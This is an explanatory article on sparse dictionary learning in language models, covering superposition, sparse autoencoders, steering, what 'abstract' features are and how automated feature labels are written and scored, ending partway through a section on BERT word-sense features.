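# Abstract Concepts and Reasoning Patterns in the Sparse Dictionaries of Language Models

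## What a sparse dictionary is and what "abstract" can mean

Sparse dictionary learning is a method for studying the inside of a neural network. It breaks a language model's internal activity into many parts, called features, each of which is active on only a small share of the text the model reads. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a place, a point of grammar, a kind of coding mistake or an expression of doubt. Some of these concepts are abstract, and researchers disagree about whether the features found for them track the concept itself or something simpler that tends to accompany it. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what a feature is mathematically and what "abstract" means. The word has several meanings in this field, and a feature can be abstract in one sense but not in the others.

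### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most language models are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of layers. At each token position in each layer, a transformer computes a list of numbers called the activation vector. A list of n numbers can be treated as an arrow in n-dimensional space, so it has a length, a direction and an angle with another arrow.

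A layer does not overwrite the vector that it receives. It computes something from it and adds the result. *CircuitSteer* (2026), a paper on controlling model behaviour, writes the rule in a form equivalent to

h(next) = h + F(h)

where h is the vector that enters the layer and F(h) is the layer's contribution. F has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network, the MLP, which works on each position separately. The running total is the residual stream. Halfway up the stack it holds the sum of everything that the earlier layers have put out, and this is one reason why Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, took their activation vectors from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in March 2024. They suspected that training spreads many features over several layers, and in the residual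 stream the scattered contributions add up.

### Concepts as directions, and more concepts than dimensions

A neuron is a single coordinate inside the MLP. A few neurons in language models respond to one recognisable thing, but most do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is usually called polysemantic.

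Two hypotheses address this problem. The first, the linear representation hypothesis, holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors, which need not be the axis of any neuron. The activation vector is then approximately a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near that of "queen". The hypothesis restricts only how the result of a computation is represented. Deciding whether a passage is sarcastic can take complicated, nonlinear computation, as long as the result is added to the vector along a fixed direction.

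The second hypothesis, superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles can grow exponentially with n (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition*). Because these directions overlap a little, they interfere with one another, and strong activity along one looks like weak activity along another. Whether representing more concepts is worth the interference depends on how often the concepts occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to store five artificial variables of unequal importance in two dimensions and then recover them. When the variables were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each variable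 was zero 80% of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a smaller example that can be checked by hand. Two independent variables, f₁ and f₂, each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and both are stored in the single number h = f₁ − f₂. To read them back, f₁ is estimated as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h), where the function ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Both estimates are correct unless both variables are 1, in which case they cancel and h is 0. This readout preserves a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each variable's variance, which is about 99% at p = 0.01. The best linear readout never preserves more than 50%, however rarely the variables are 1. Superposition works here because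 the variables are rarely 1 and the readout is nonlinear, and the method below relies on both conditions.

Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues give a counterexample in which two concepts lie along two neuron axes. If the arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both concepts, but the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. Their definition therefore requires that the directions overlap and that a single procedure can recover all the values to a stated accuracy. Researchers can verify this directly in toy networks, but the evidence for large networks is more indirect because nobody knows the true list of concepts in advance. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Two years later Templeton and colleagues, who had by then relied on the idea a good deal, called it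 a useful theory that "still isn't that tested".

### The sparse autoencoder

If both hypotheses hold, every activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of a few directions from a very long list, and the task is to find the list. Statisticians and neuroscientists had worked on this problem for decades under the name of dictionary learning, and Yun and colleagues brought it to transformers in 2021 with a dictionary for the model BERT. The version that most later work uses is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a network of two layers. The first, the encoder, turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature activations:

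fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The second, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from that list:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here eᵢ and bᵢ are the encoder's weights and offset for feature i, dᵢ is the feature's direction, and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these over a great many activation vectors so as to make the following quantity small on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty on total feature activity, and λ sets its strength. The penalty multiplies each activation by ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the feature's direction. Without this factor, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match. After training, one can rescale each direction to length 1 and multiply its activation by the original length. *A Geometric View for Understanding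 Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a common variant, Top-K, which drops the penalty and keeps only the k highest-scoring features for each vector.

A small example shows what the penalty does. Suppose the space has two dimensions and the dictionary has three directions, all of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation vector is (1.2, 1.6). The first two directions reconstruct it exactly with activations of 1.2 and 1.6, for an L1 penalty of 2.8. The third direction alone also reconstructs it exactly, with an activation of 2.0 and a penalty of 2.0. Both reconstructions have zero error, so the lower penalty favors using the third direction alone.

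An encoder that reused the decoder's directions would switch on all three features, because the vector's dot products with those directions are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. If the first feature instead has encoder weights of (1, −0.75), its score is exactly 0 for this vector and still 1 for the vector (1, 0). This is why the encoder usually has its own weights.

The example also shows two weaknesses. First, the penalty pushes activations slightly below the correct value. With λ = 0.4, the activation that minimizes the loss for the third direction is 1.8 instead of 2.0, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small error. Templeton and colleagues list this effect, called shrinkage, among the defects of their own dictionaries. The second weakness is more fundamental: the shortest description may not be the one the network uses. Suppose the network stored two separate concepts along (1, 0) and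 (0, 1), and the two often occurred together in the ratio of three to four. A dictionary with a direction for the combination would still have a lower loss on those occasions. Nothing in the training objective tests whether the network itself uses that combined direction.

Bricken and colleagues tried several more powerful methods of finding sparse descriptions but preferred the sparse autoencoder for two reasons. First, it can handle very large amounts of data (they trained theirs on 8 billion activation vectors). Second, a stronger algorithm might recover information from the vector that the model itself cannot extract. Solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, so a network's next layer is certainly not doing that. A sparse autoencoder resembles an MLP layer, so what it can extract is closer to what the model could extract.

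Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activation vectors. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The model could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in this dictionary. A missing feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

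The word "feature" has two uses in this literature. Elhage and colleagues mean a property of the input that the network itself represents. Most work on SAEs means an entry in the learned dictionary, which is at best an estimate of such a property. It is clearer to use "feature" for the entry and "concept" for whatever a person thinks the entry stands for. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Zhang and colleagues add that a direction alone does not determine a concept. The encoder's weights, the offset and the activation rule together determine which inputs activate the feature, and in practice people infer its meaning from those inputs.

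### Steering

A feature thus has two sides. The encoder determines when it is active, and the direction dᵢ determines what its activity contributes to the activation vector. Steering uses the second side. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream and watches how the output changes:

x' = x + g · f_max · d

Here d is the direction, scaled to length 1, f_max is the feature's highest activation in some large body of text, and g is the strength the researcher chooses. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the formula in this form. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) explains that f_max is included because features differ widely in their usual range, and scaling by the maximum ties the push to the size of the model's own activations. The method again assumes the linear representation hypothesis, as *Qwen-Scope*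 (2026) spells out. If concepts are directions, a push along a concept's direction should move the computation towards that concept.

Templeton and colleagues use a closely related method, clamping, which fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value whatever the text. They leave unchanged the part of the vector that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Clamping amounts to adding (g · f_max − f(x)) · d, so the two methods have the same effect wherever the feature would otherwise be inactive. When they clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its maximum activation, the model described itself as the bridge.

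The pushes are large. In the example above, if the third feature had a maximum of 5 and g were 2, steering would turn (1.2, 1.6) into (7.2, 9.6), an arrow six times as long. Templeton and colleagues report that interesting effects usually required values outside the feature's normal range, mostly between −10 and 10 times its maximum. At around 100 times the maximum, the output typically became nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. They suspect that a single feature must be exaggerated because several related features are active at once in ordinary text. A visible effect shows that the direction can influence the output, but *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) warns against treating steering results as evidence that a feature encodes reasoning.

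### Four senses of "abstract"

Templeton and colleagues use "abstract" for at least four different properties. They describe their features as "highly abstract" and explain that the features are multilingual, extend to images, and respond both to discussions of a thing and to instances of it. Elsewhere in the paper, they count sarcasm and errors in code as more abstract than famous people and places, which seems to concern the kind of concept and has little to do with languages or images.

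A feature can be independent of form, meaning that it responds to the same content in different wordings, languages or media. For example, Templeton and colleagues fed the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation in every example. It was also active on photographs of the bridge, although the dictionary was trained only on text. Yet the feature's concept is very concrete, since nearly all of its strongest activations concern a single physical object.

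A feature can be broad, meaning that it covers many unlike things, without being independent of form. One broad feature, which Templeton and colleagues label "transit infrastructure", is active on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. The same dictionaries contain features for elements of programming syntax, which are broad in that they apply to programs written for any purpose. But the syntax features that Templeton and colleagues picked out using Python examples carried over to related languages such as Java and not to distant ones such as Haskell.

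Some features depend on context, meaning that whether they are active depends on more of the earlier text than the token and its immediate neighbours. Templeton and colleagues found features for particular positions in a list, whatever the items are. One cannot tell from a name or a letter alone that it is third in a list. These features were not active on the first line of the lists, probably because only the second line makes it clear that there is a list. The relevant context is short here but may run to pages in other cases. A position in a list is a very narrow concept, so dependence on context does not imply breadth. Conversely, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge can be independent of language and still need only the name to be active.

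In the fourth sense, a feature is abstract if it plays a part in a computation, for instance as an intermediate result, and does not merely describe the text. Templeton and colleagues prompted the model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The prompt does not mention California, but a California feature was active, and it was among the five features whose removal most affected the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". This feature is narrow, since it is about one state, and it ranked only 97th by activity. Of the ten most active features on that prompt, only three were among the ten with the largest effect. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts they found only features close to the input or the output, so the example shows that such intermediate features exist, but not that they are common.

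One can look for the first three properties by choosing texts and checking where the feature is active, but the fourth requires an intervention. Shi and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their scale of six claims about a feature. The first is that the activation vector carries some information about the feature. The claims become causal only at the fifth level, which is that changing the feature changes behaviour through the proposed pathway. The sixth is that the account predicts the results of experiments it was not fitted to. A feature may pass the early levels and fail the later ones, since a model may not use all the information in an activation vector.

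The difference matters most where a label sounds alarming. A feature that is active on stories about liars, in many languages and kinds of plot, is independent of form and broad, and might deserve the label "deception" on those grounds. This doesn't show that the feature takes part when the model produces a false statement. Templeton and colleagues similarly distinguish knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying.

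### Two senses of "hierarchical"

"Hierarchical" is also ambiguous, though less so. In one sense it refers to the layers of the model. Early layers are close to the input tokens, and later layers build on what the early ones computed, so we might expect features to become more abstract in later layers, at least until the model has to predict a particular next word. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer partly because they expected abstract features there. They also contrast Sonnet's features with those of the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues had studied, where typical features responded to Arabic script or DNA sequences, or predicted biology nouns after the word "the". The contrast fits the expectation, but it can't separate the effect of depth from that of size, because Sonnet is both deeper and far larger.

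In the other sense, a concept is abstract if it contains more specific ones, as "animal" contains "dog". The framework of Zhang and colleagues defines this precisely by treating concepts as sets of inputs. A general concept contains a specific one if every input that belongs to the specific concept also belongs to the general one. Something similar appears as dictionaries get larger. The smallest of the three dictionaries for Sonnet had one San Francisco feature, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, each more specific than the original. This is called feature splitting. A related problem is feature absorption, in which a general feature stops activating on the cases that a specific one has taken over.

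The two hierarchies need not match. An early-layer feature might respond to the word "bank" and a later one to financial institutions. The second is more abstract in the sense of layers, but neither contains the other, since rivers have banks and many lenders go by other names. Conversely, all fourteen San Francisco features come from the same layer of the same model, so the broad one does not come from a later stage of processing than the narrow ones. The layers are part of the model, but the number of San Francisco features depends at least partly on the dictionary size the researchers chose.

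## How a feature gets a label and how the label is scored

Training a sparse autoencoder produces directions and activations, but not labels. A person or a language model labels a feature afterwards by reading passages on which it is active and writing down what they have in common, such as "transit infrastructure". The label is a hypothesis, and it can fit those passages but fail on others. Researchers score labels in several ways, most of which test only part of what a reader would take the label to mean.

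### From examples to a description

Labelling usually takes three steps. First, researchers run the model over a large body of text and record where each feature is active and how strongly. For each feature, they then select some of the recorded passages, often those where it is most active (the top-activating examples), and give them to an explainer, a person or language model that writes a short description. Finally, a scorer, usually a second language model, tests the description on passages the explainer has not seen.

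Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open version of this procedure and ran it on dictionaries for two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They recorded activations over 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, they gave 40 passages of 32 tokens each to the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, with the active tokens between markers and their strengths listed after each passage. One feature was active in passages containing phrases such as "quickly circle back" and "forced to retreat", and the explainer described it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. Labeling a million features this way costs about $200, and the labels scored about as well as labels that people wrote.

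The procedure does not work for every feature. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 30% of the features in an average layer were active no more than 200 times in the 10 million tokens, and 15% were never active. The short passages are a bigger problem for abstract features. If a feature depends on something several paragraphs back, a 32-token passage will not contain what the explainer needs. Paulo and colleagues left such features for later work.

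The choice of passages also affects the label. When the explainer was given only top-activating examples, its labels were concise and fitted those examples well, but often failed on passages where the feature was more weakly active. Passages chosen at random from all the activations gave labels that covered more of the range but sometimes fitted the strongest examples less well. Taking equal numbers of passages from each tenth of the range could produce labels too broad to be informative. Testing a label written from the strongest examples only on other strong examples will not show where it fails on weaker ones.

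### An early warning from BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google found a worse problem with top-activating examples when they read them by eye for *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the language model BERT and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that most activated a given neuron in the last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and reported a historical event. Those from a collection of novels included descriptions of people taking a document out of a briefcase and a business card out of a pocket. Someone with only one of these collections would have had a clear and consistent label for the neuron, but the label would have been different for each collection.

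Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top-activating set or a random one. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets for neurons and 14% of the random sets, so the patterns were real properties of the sentences. But both also saw a pattern in 82% of the top-activating sets for random directions, which there was no reason to think BERT used. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

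Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources. Each collection occupies its own region of the space of activation vectors, so distinct that a linear classifier can tell the collections apart. Nearby sentences within a region tend to be alike, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to share something. People also differ in how readily they find patterns: one annotator found 23 in 40 sets, while another found 40 in 25. A later paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), attributes the conflicting results to subtle polysemanticity. If so, sparse dictionaries should help, since researchers train them to separate concepts that share a neuron. But they do not obviously help with the resemblance between neighbouring sentences, which affected random directions as much as neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues found some directions that tracked the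 same words in all four collections, and they advise testing any interpretation on more than one dataset.

### Simulation

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write and score descriptions of neurons in an older model, GPT-2. To score a description, they gave GPT-4 the description and a passage, without the activations, and had it predict how strongly the neuron would activate on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, where 1 is a perfect match up to scale and 0 is chance.

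Suppose a neuron's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and GPT-4 predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, although the prediction misses one of the two active tokens. Large values dominate the calculation, so a label can score very well without explaining the weak activations.

OpenAI's blog post of the same title reports labels for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. The vast majority scored poorly, and just over 1,000, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions in light of them. Templeton and colleagues applied the same kind of test to Claude 3 Sonnet, with Claude 3 Opus as both explainer and scorer. On average, the activations of 100 randomly chosen sparse features were easier to predict than those of 100 randomly chosen neurons.

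Even labels with the best scores can be wrong. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether each neuron was active on all texts about the concept in GPT-4's label and on no others. They also tested whether changing the neuron changed how the model handled the concept. The labels in which GPT-4 had most confidence had high error rates on the first test, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect on the second. The scores are likely misleading in part because of how test passages are chosen. Paulo and colleagues point out that simulation usually concentrates on passages where the neuron or feature is active, which for a sparse feature are less than 0.01% of the relevant ones, so a label that is far too broad can still score well.

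### Detection, fuzzing and cheaper scores

Paulo and colleagues therefore treat a label as a classifier, which should separate passages that activate the feature from passages that do not. In detection, the scorer is given the label and a passage and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the scorer predicts whether those tokens activate the feature.

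The detection and fuzzing scores reveal different mistakes. For example, a feature might be active on the word "the" only in texts about biology, but be labeled "the word 'the'". This label scores well on fuzzing, because the correct marks are always on "the" and most of the false ones are on other words. It scores badly on detection, because almost every English passage contains "the" and the label doesn't help the scorer pick out the biological ones. A label that gets the subject right but the tokens wrong can score well on detection and badly on fuzzing.

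Paulo and colleagues also tried surprisal scoring, which measures how much the label helps a language model predict the activating passages, and embedding scoring, which converts the label and passages into vectors and measures their similarity. The table gives each method's estimated cost for 100 passages per feature and the rank correlation of its scores with people's ratings of 81 labels. The costs in the first three rows assume Llama 70B as the scorer.

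| Score | Task | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation on each token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Pick out the passages that activate the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Judge whether the marked tokens are the active ones | $676 | 0.69 |
| Surprisal | Predict the passage with the help of the label | – | 0.34 |
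| Embedding | Compare label and passage as vectors | about $50 | 0.32 |

Cost was part of the motivation, since a dictionary may have millions of features. Fuzzing scores also agreed with human judgments more closely than simulation scores did, and fuzzing cost at most a fifth as much.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues wanted to know how reliably a concept is present when its feature is active, which they call specificity. In earlier work the same group had studied features for things like Arabic script, where one can list the relevant tokens and count. No such list exists for neuroscience or for tourist attractions. They had Claude 3 Opus read about 1,000 activations of each of four features and rate how well the label matched the text on a scale from 0 to 3:

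- 0: the label is irrelevant to the whole passage.
- 1: the label is related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted text.
- 2: the label is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the context near it.
- 3: the label cleanly identifies the highlighted text.

The four features were the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Templeton and colleagues chose them because their labels are easy to judge, and did not present the features as typical.

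Claude 3 Opus rated the strongest activations of all four features as highly consistent with their labels. The Golden Gate Bridge feature's strongest activations are essentially all on references to the bridge, while its weaker ones extend to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. The transit feature is weakly active even on assembly instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts. Several explanations of these weak activations fit the ratings. Activation strength might represent Sonnet's confidence that the concept is present, or the feature might respond most to central cases and a little to related ones. The dictionary might have separated the concepts badly, or other features that are not quite at right angles to this one might interfere. The label might also be slightly wrong in a way that only shows at low activations.

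*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a forum post by someone who had worked on sparse autoencoders, is more critical. Weak activations are far more common than strong ones, and Opus rated the bridge irrelevant to most passages where the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active. The post estimates, by eye from the published graph, that the label fits less than 10% of the activations, and compares it to calling water "the drowning liquid". This matters less for steering a model by clamping a feature at ten times its maximum, which only requires understanding the strong activations. But shutting a system down whenever its "code error" feature became active would cause many false alarms, and a higher threshold would miss some real errors.

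Templeton and colleagues had anticipated this point. They do not expect very weak activations to mean much, and they argue that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. They had also seen that rounding small activations down to zero can make features more specific without much loss in reconstruction. In the comments on the forum post, another researcher proposed weighting activations by strength. If 10 activations of strength 10 concern the bridge and 90 of strength 0.5 do not, the label covers 10% of the activations but 69% of the total activity. The same researcher granted that removing the small activations makes the model's predictions somewhat worse, so they are not pure noise.

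The reply seems right for steering and for explaining what a strongly active feature contributes. It does not help with the alarm, where the problem is how often the feature is active for other reasons. Such a label needs a threshold, and the ratings support the claim "Golden Gate Bridge, when strongly active".

### Why sensitivity is harder, especially for abstract features

Specificity is judged only on passages where a feature is active, so a feature that responded to one mention of the bridge in a hundred could still have perfect ratings. Sensitivity is how reliably the feature is active when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues say they had no rigorous way to measure it at scale.

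Finding examples of the concept without bias is one difficulty. It is manageable for the bridge, where the forum commentator suggested searching a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting the feature's activations on it. Deception has no such phrase. Searching for words like "lie" and "deceive" finds people talking about deception but misses most cases of it, because a good lie reads like a true statement. A model asked to write examples may produce only obvious ones.

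The other difficulty is that the label may be broader than the feature. Suppose a feature responds to suspects who lie to the police in crime fiction, and the explainer calls it "deception". It will be silent on tax fraud, and a test based on the label will count this as low sensitivity although the feature does its narrower job perfectly. Templeton and colleagues expect this problem to grow as features become more abstract. (Paulo and colleagues use the same two words for the label as a classifier of passages, which nearly reverses them. When they report that labels from top-activating examples have high specificity and low sensitivity, they mean that such labels correctly exclude passages where the feature is inactive but miss many where it is active.)

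Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoid the second difficulty in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by not using a label. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a feature and had it write 10 similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. Adding an automatic label to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the labels were sometimes too general. This is some evidence that labels broader than their features are a problem in practice.

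They applied the method to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. However, of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 on a standard automatic test, 82 (about one in sixteen) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning that they failed to activate on at least half of the texts that closely resembled their own examples. Of these, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. To check whether GPT-4.1-mini had caused the failures, human judges compared 62 of the passages that had failed to activate a feature with ones that did activate it. They rated 79% of the failures "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83% of further real examples mixed in as a control. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, as when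 a feature for algebra prevents a more general one for mathematics from activating.

The results could be worse for abstract features, because Tian and colleagues had to leave many of them out. They kept only features that were active at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and that stayed active when the passages were cut to a short snippet. This excluded 79% of the features in the million-feature dictionaries. Features that depend on a long context were among the most likely to be excluded.

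Other researchers keep the label and score it in several ways at once. *FADE* (Puri and colleagues, 2025) combines four measures. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), a paper whose labels follow a structured language instead of free prose, describes how to compute them. For clarity, a model writes passages from the label alone, and the score is high if they activate the feature more than random text does. For responsiveness and purity, a model rates existing passages as 0, 1 or 2 for how well they match the label, and the ambiguous 1s are discarded. Responsiveness measures how the feature reacts to matching passages, so it is close to sensitivity. Purity measures whether the passages with high activations match the label, which is close to specificity. The fourth measure, faithfulness, concerns the output of the model being studied. Puri and colleagues conclude that methods relying on a single measure,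 such as simulation, often give incomplete or misleading descriptions.

### Labels from what a feature does to the output

A description of the texts that activate a feature can be accurate and still miss the feature's function. OpenAI's post gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word should begin with a capital letter, or it might count sentences. The top-activating examples would look the same in both cases.

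Paulo and colleagues found a feature near the output of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words to do with reputation. It has no simple description in terms of the preceding text, because it is active wherever such a word is likely to come next, and the contexts in which that happens have little else in common. Its label scored only 0.6 on detection. To describe the effect directly, they let the model continue a prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature steered, and measure how much more probable the label becomes to a scorer that reads the steered text:

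S = average log p(label | steered text) − average log p(label | ordinary text)

They compare features only at the same steering strength, measured by how far steering shifts the model's predictions, because any feature is easy to describe if it is pushed so hard that the model can only repeat one word. Features whose ordinary labels scored poorly on fuzzing tended to do slightly better on this score. Some features that look uninterpretable may therefore have a clear role that shows only in the model's output.

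*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) extends the idea with two ways of writing labels from a feature's effect on the output. Combining these labels with the usual one, written from top-activating examples, gave the best predictions of both what activates the feature and what it does. The output-based labels were often more abstract than the input-based labels for the same feature, so how abstract a feature appears depends partly on whether its label was written from its inputs or its outputs.

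### How far to trust a score

None of this is much use if the scores change when someone repeats the measurement. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity on dictionaries for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied the body of text, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer model and the wording of the label, one at a time, and looked at how the scores of the same features changed. Their main measure is the intraclass correlation:

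ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features measures how much a feature's score changes from one run to the next. An ICC close to 1 means the scores mostly reflect differences between the features. Van der Ben and colleagues call an ICC below 0.5 poor.

Every score agreed poorly between random draws from the same text. The ICC was about zero for simulation and purity on both models, 0.18 and 0.07 for detection, and 0.35 and 0.16 for fuzzing. For every score except fuzzing, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. This instability did not show in the averages. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four different bodies of text. Detection was the most stable score overall, with ICCs of 0.75 and 0.85 when the explainer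 changed. The ICC for fuzzing stayed below 0.3 when only the wording of the label changed, which suggests that fuzzing scores depend on phrasing as well as meaning.

This seems to conflict with the finding of Paulo and colleagues that fuzzing agrees best with people. Scores that are mostly noise could not agree with people that well, so the conflict probably comes from differences in setup. Van der Ben and colleagues used only one scorer and one layer of each model, with at most 267 features per condition. The ICC is also low when the features hardly differ from one another, even if each score changes only a little. A feature that scores differently on Wikipedia and on computer code may be specific to one of them, although this cannot explain why scores change when a new sample is drawn from the same text.

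The draw affects comparisons between types of sparse autoencoder most. For simulation on Pythia, it accounted for 59% of the variance in the scores, while the type of autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with new draws and reporting how stable the scores are. A single high score for one feature is weak evidence that its label is right, so it's better to look at how else researchers tested the feature.

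### What kind of thing a label names

Even a label that passes all these tests can be ambiguous. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a feature need not correspond to a concept in the philosopher's sense. A concept, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", stands for a thing or a category. A proposition, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge is large", can be true or false. An attitude, such as belief, desire or a degree of confidence, is a relation to a proposition. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough to identify the model's propositions or its attitudes to them. For example, if the features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to.

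Chalmers thinks many features in Claude 3 Sonnet probably correspond to concepts, but others are less clear. The feature for unsafe code might stand for the proposition that this code is unsafe. A feature might also encode the model's own uncertainty, which would be an attitude. The sycophancy feature could instead mark a disposition of the model, since a person can flatter without thinking about flattery or even having the concept. Published results do not settle these cases, and he prefers the neutral word "feature" for all of them.

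The usual scores test only whether a text matches a label, so they cannot show whether a feature marks the model's own behaviour or just the topic. A scorer given the label "sycophancy" would accept both an essay on court flatterers and a reply that gushes over a user's bad poem. Telling the two apart would require comparing the feature's activity on replies in which the model flatters the user with its activity on replies in which the model discusses flattery without flattering anyone.

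## Word senses, grammar and text patterns

Features for word senses and grammar are easier to check than most, because people usually agree on whether "left" is a verb in a given sentence, and linguists have annotated large bodies of text with such judgments. Nothing comparable exists for sycophancy or deception. Researchers can also use these features to test the common assumption that a language model's features become more abstract in later layers, which earlier work on image networks had supported.

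### One dictionary for every layer of BERT

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, studied a 12-layer version of BERT. BERT fills in missing words using the text on both sides, whereas a generative model uses only the earlier text. They pooled the activation vectors from all the layers and trained one dictionary on them, whereas most later researchers train a separate dictionary for each layer. The shared dictionary let them follow a single direction through the model. They expected this to work because the residual stream in later layers should still contain what the earlier layers contributed.

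Yun and colleagues used an iterative algorithm rather than an autoencoder. For each activation vector, the algorithm searched directly for the non-negative coefficients, or feature activations, that minimized the sum of reconstruction error and L1 penalty. They then adjusted the directions to fit the vectors better and repeated the two steps. Bricken and colleagues later decided against this kind of stronger method. Yun and colleagues also gave frequent words less weight so that "the" and "a" would not dominate the dictionary.

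To find where a feature emerges, they gave it an importance score in each layer, equal to the mean of its 1,000 largest coefficients there. Each feature's scores form a fairly smooth curve across the layers. A feature that is strong in the early layers fades gradually towards the end, and one that peaks late has usually been growing for several layers. The individual coordinates of BERT's vectors show no such regularity.

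Yun and colleagues sorted the features into three levels. Features that peak in early layers usually correspond to word senses (low level). Most that peak after layer 6 correspond to patterns in phrases and sentences (mid level) or across longer stretches of text (high level).

### The verb "left"

The best-tested low-level feature responds to the word "left". In layer 0, its strongest activations are on different uses of the word, including a man who left his family, the left wing of a party, a left hand and a left halfback. By layer 2, most of the strongest activations are on the verb, and by layer 4 all of them are.

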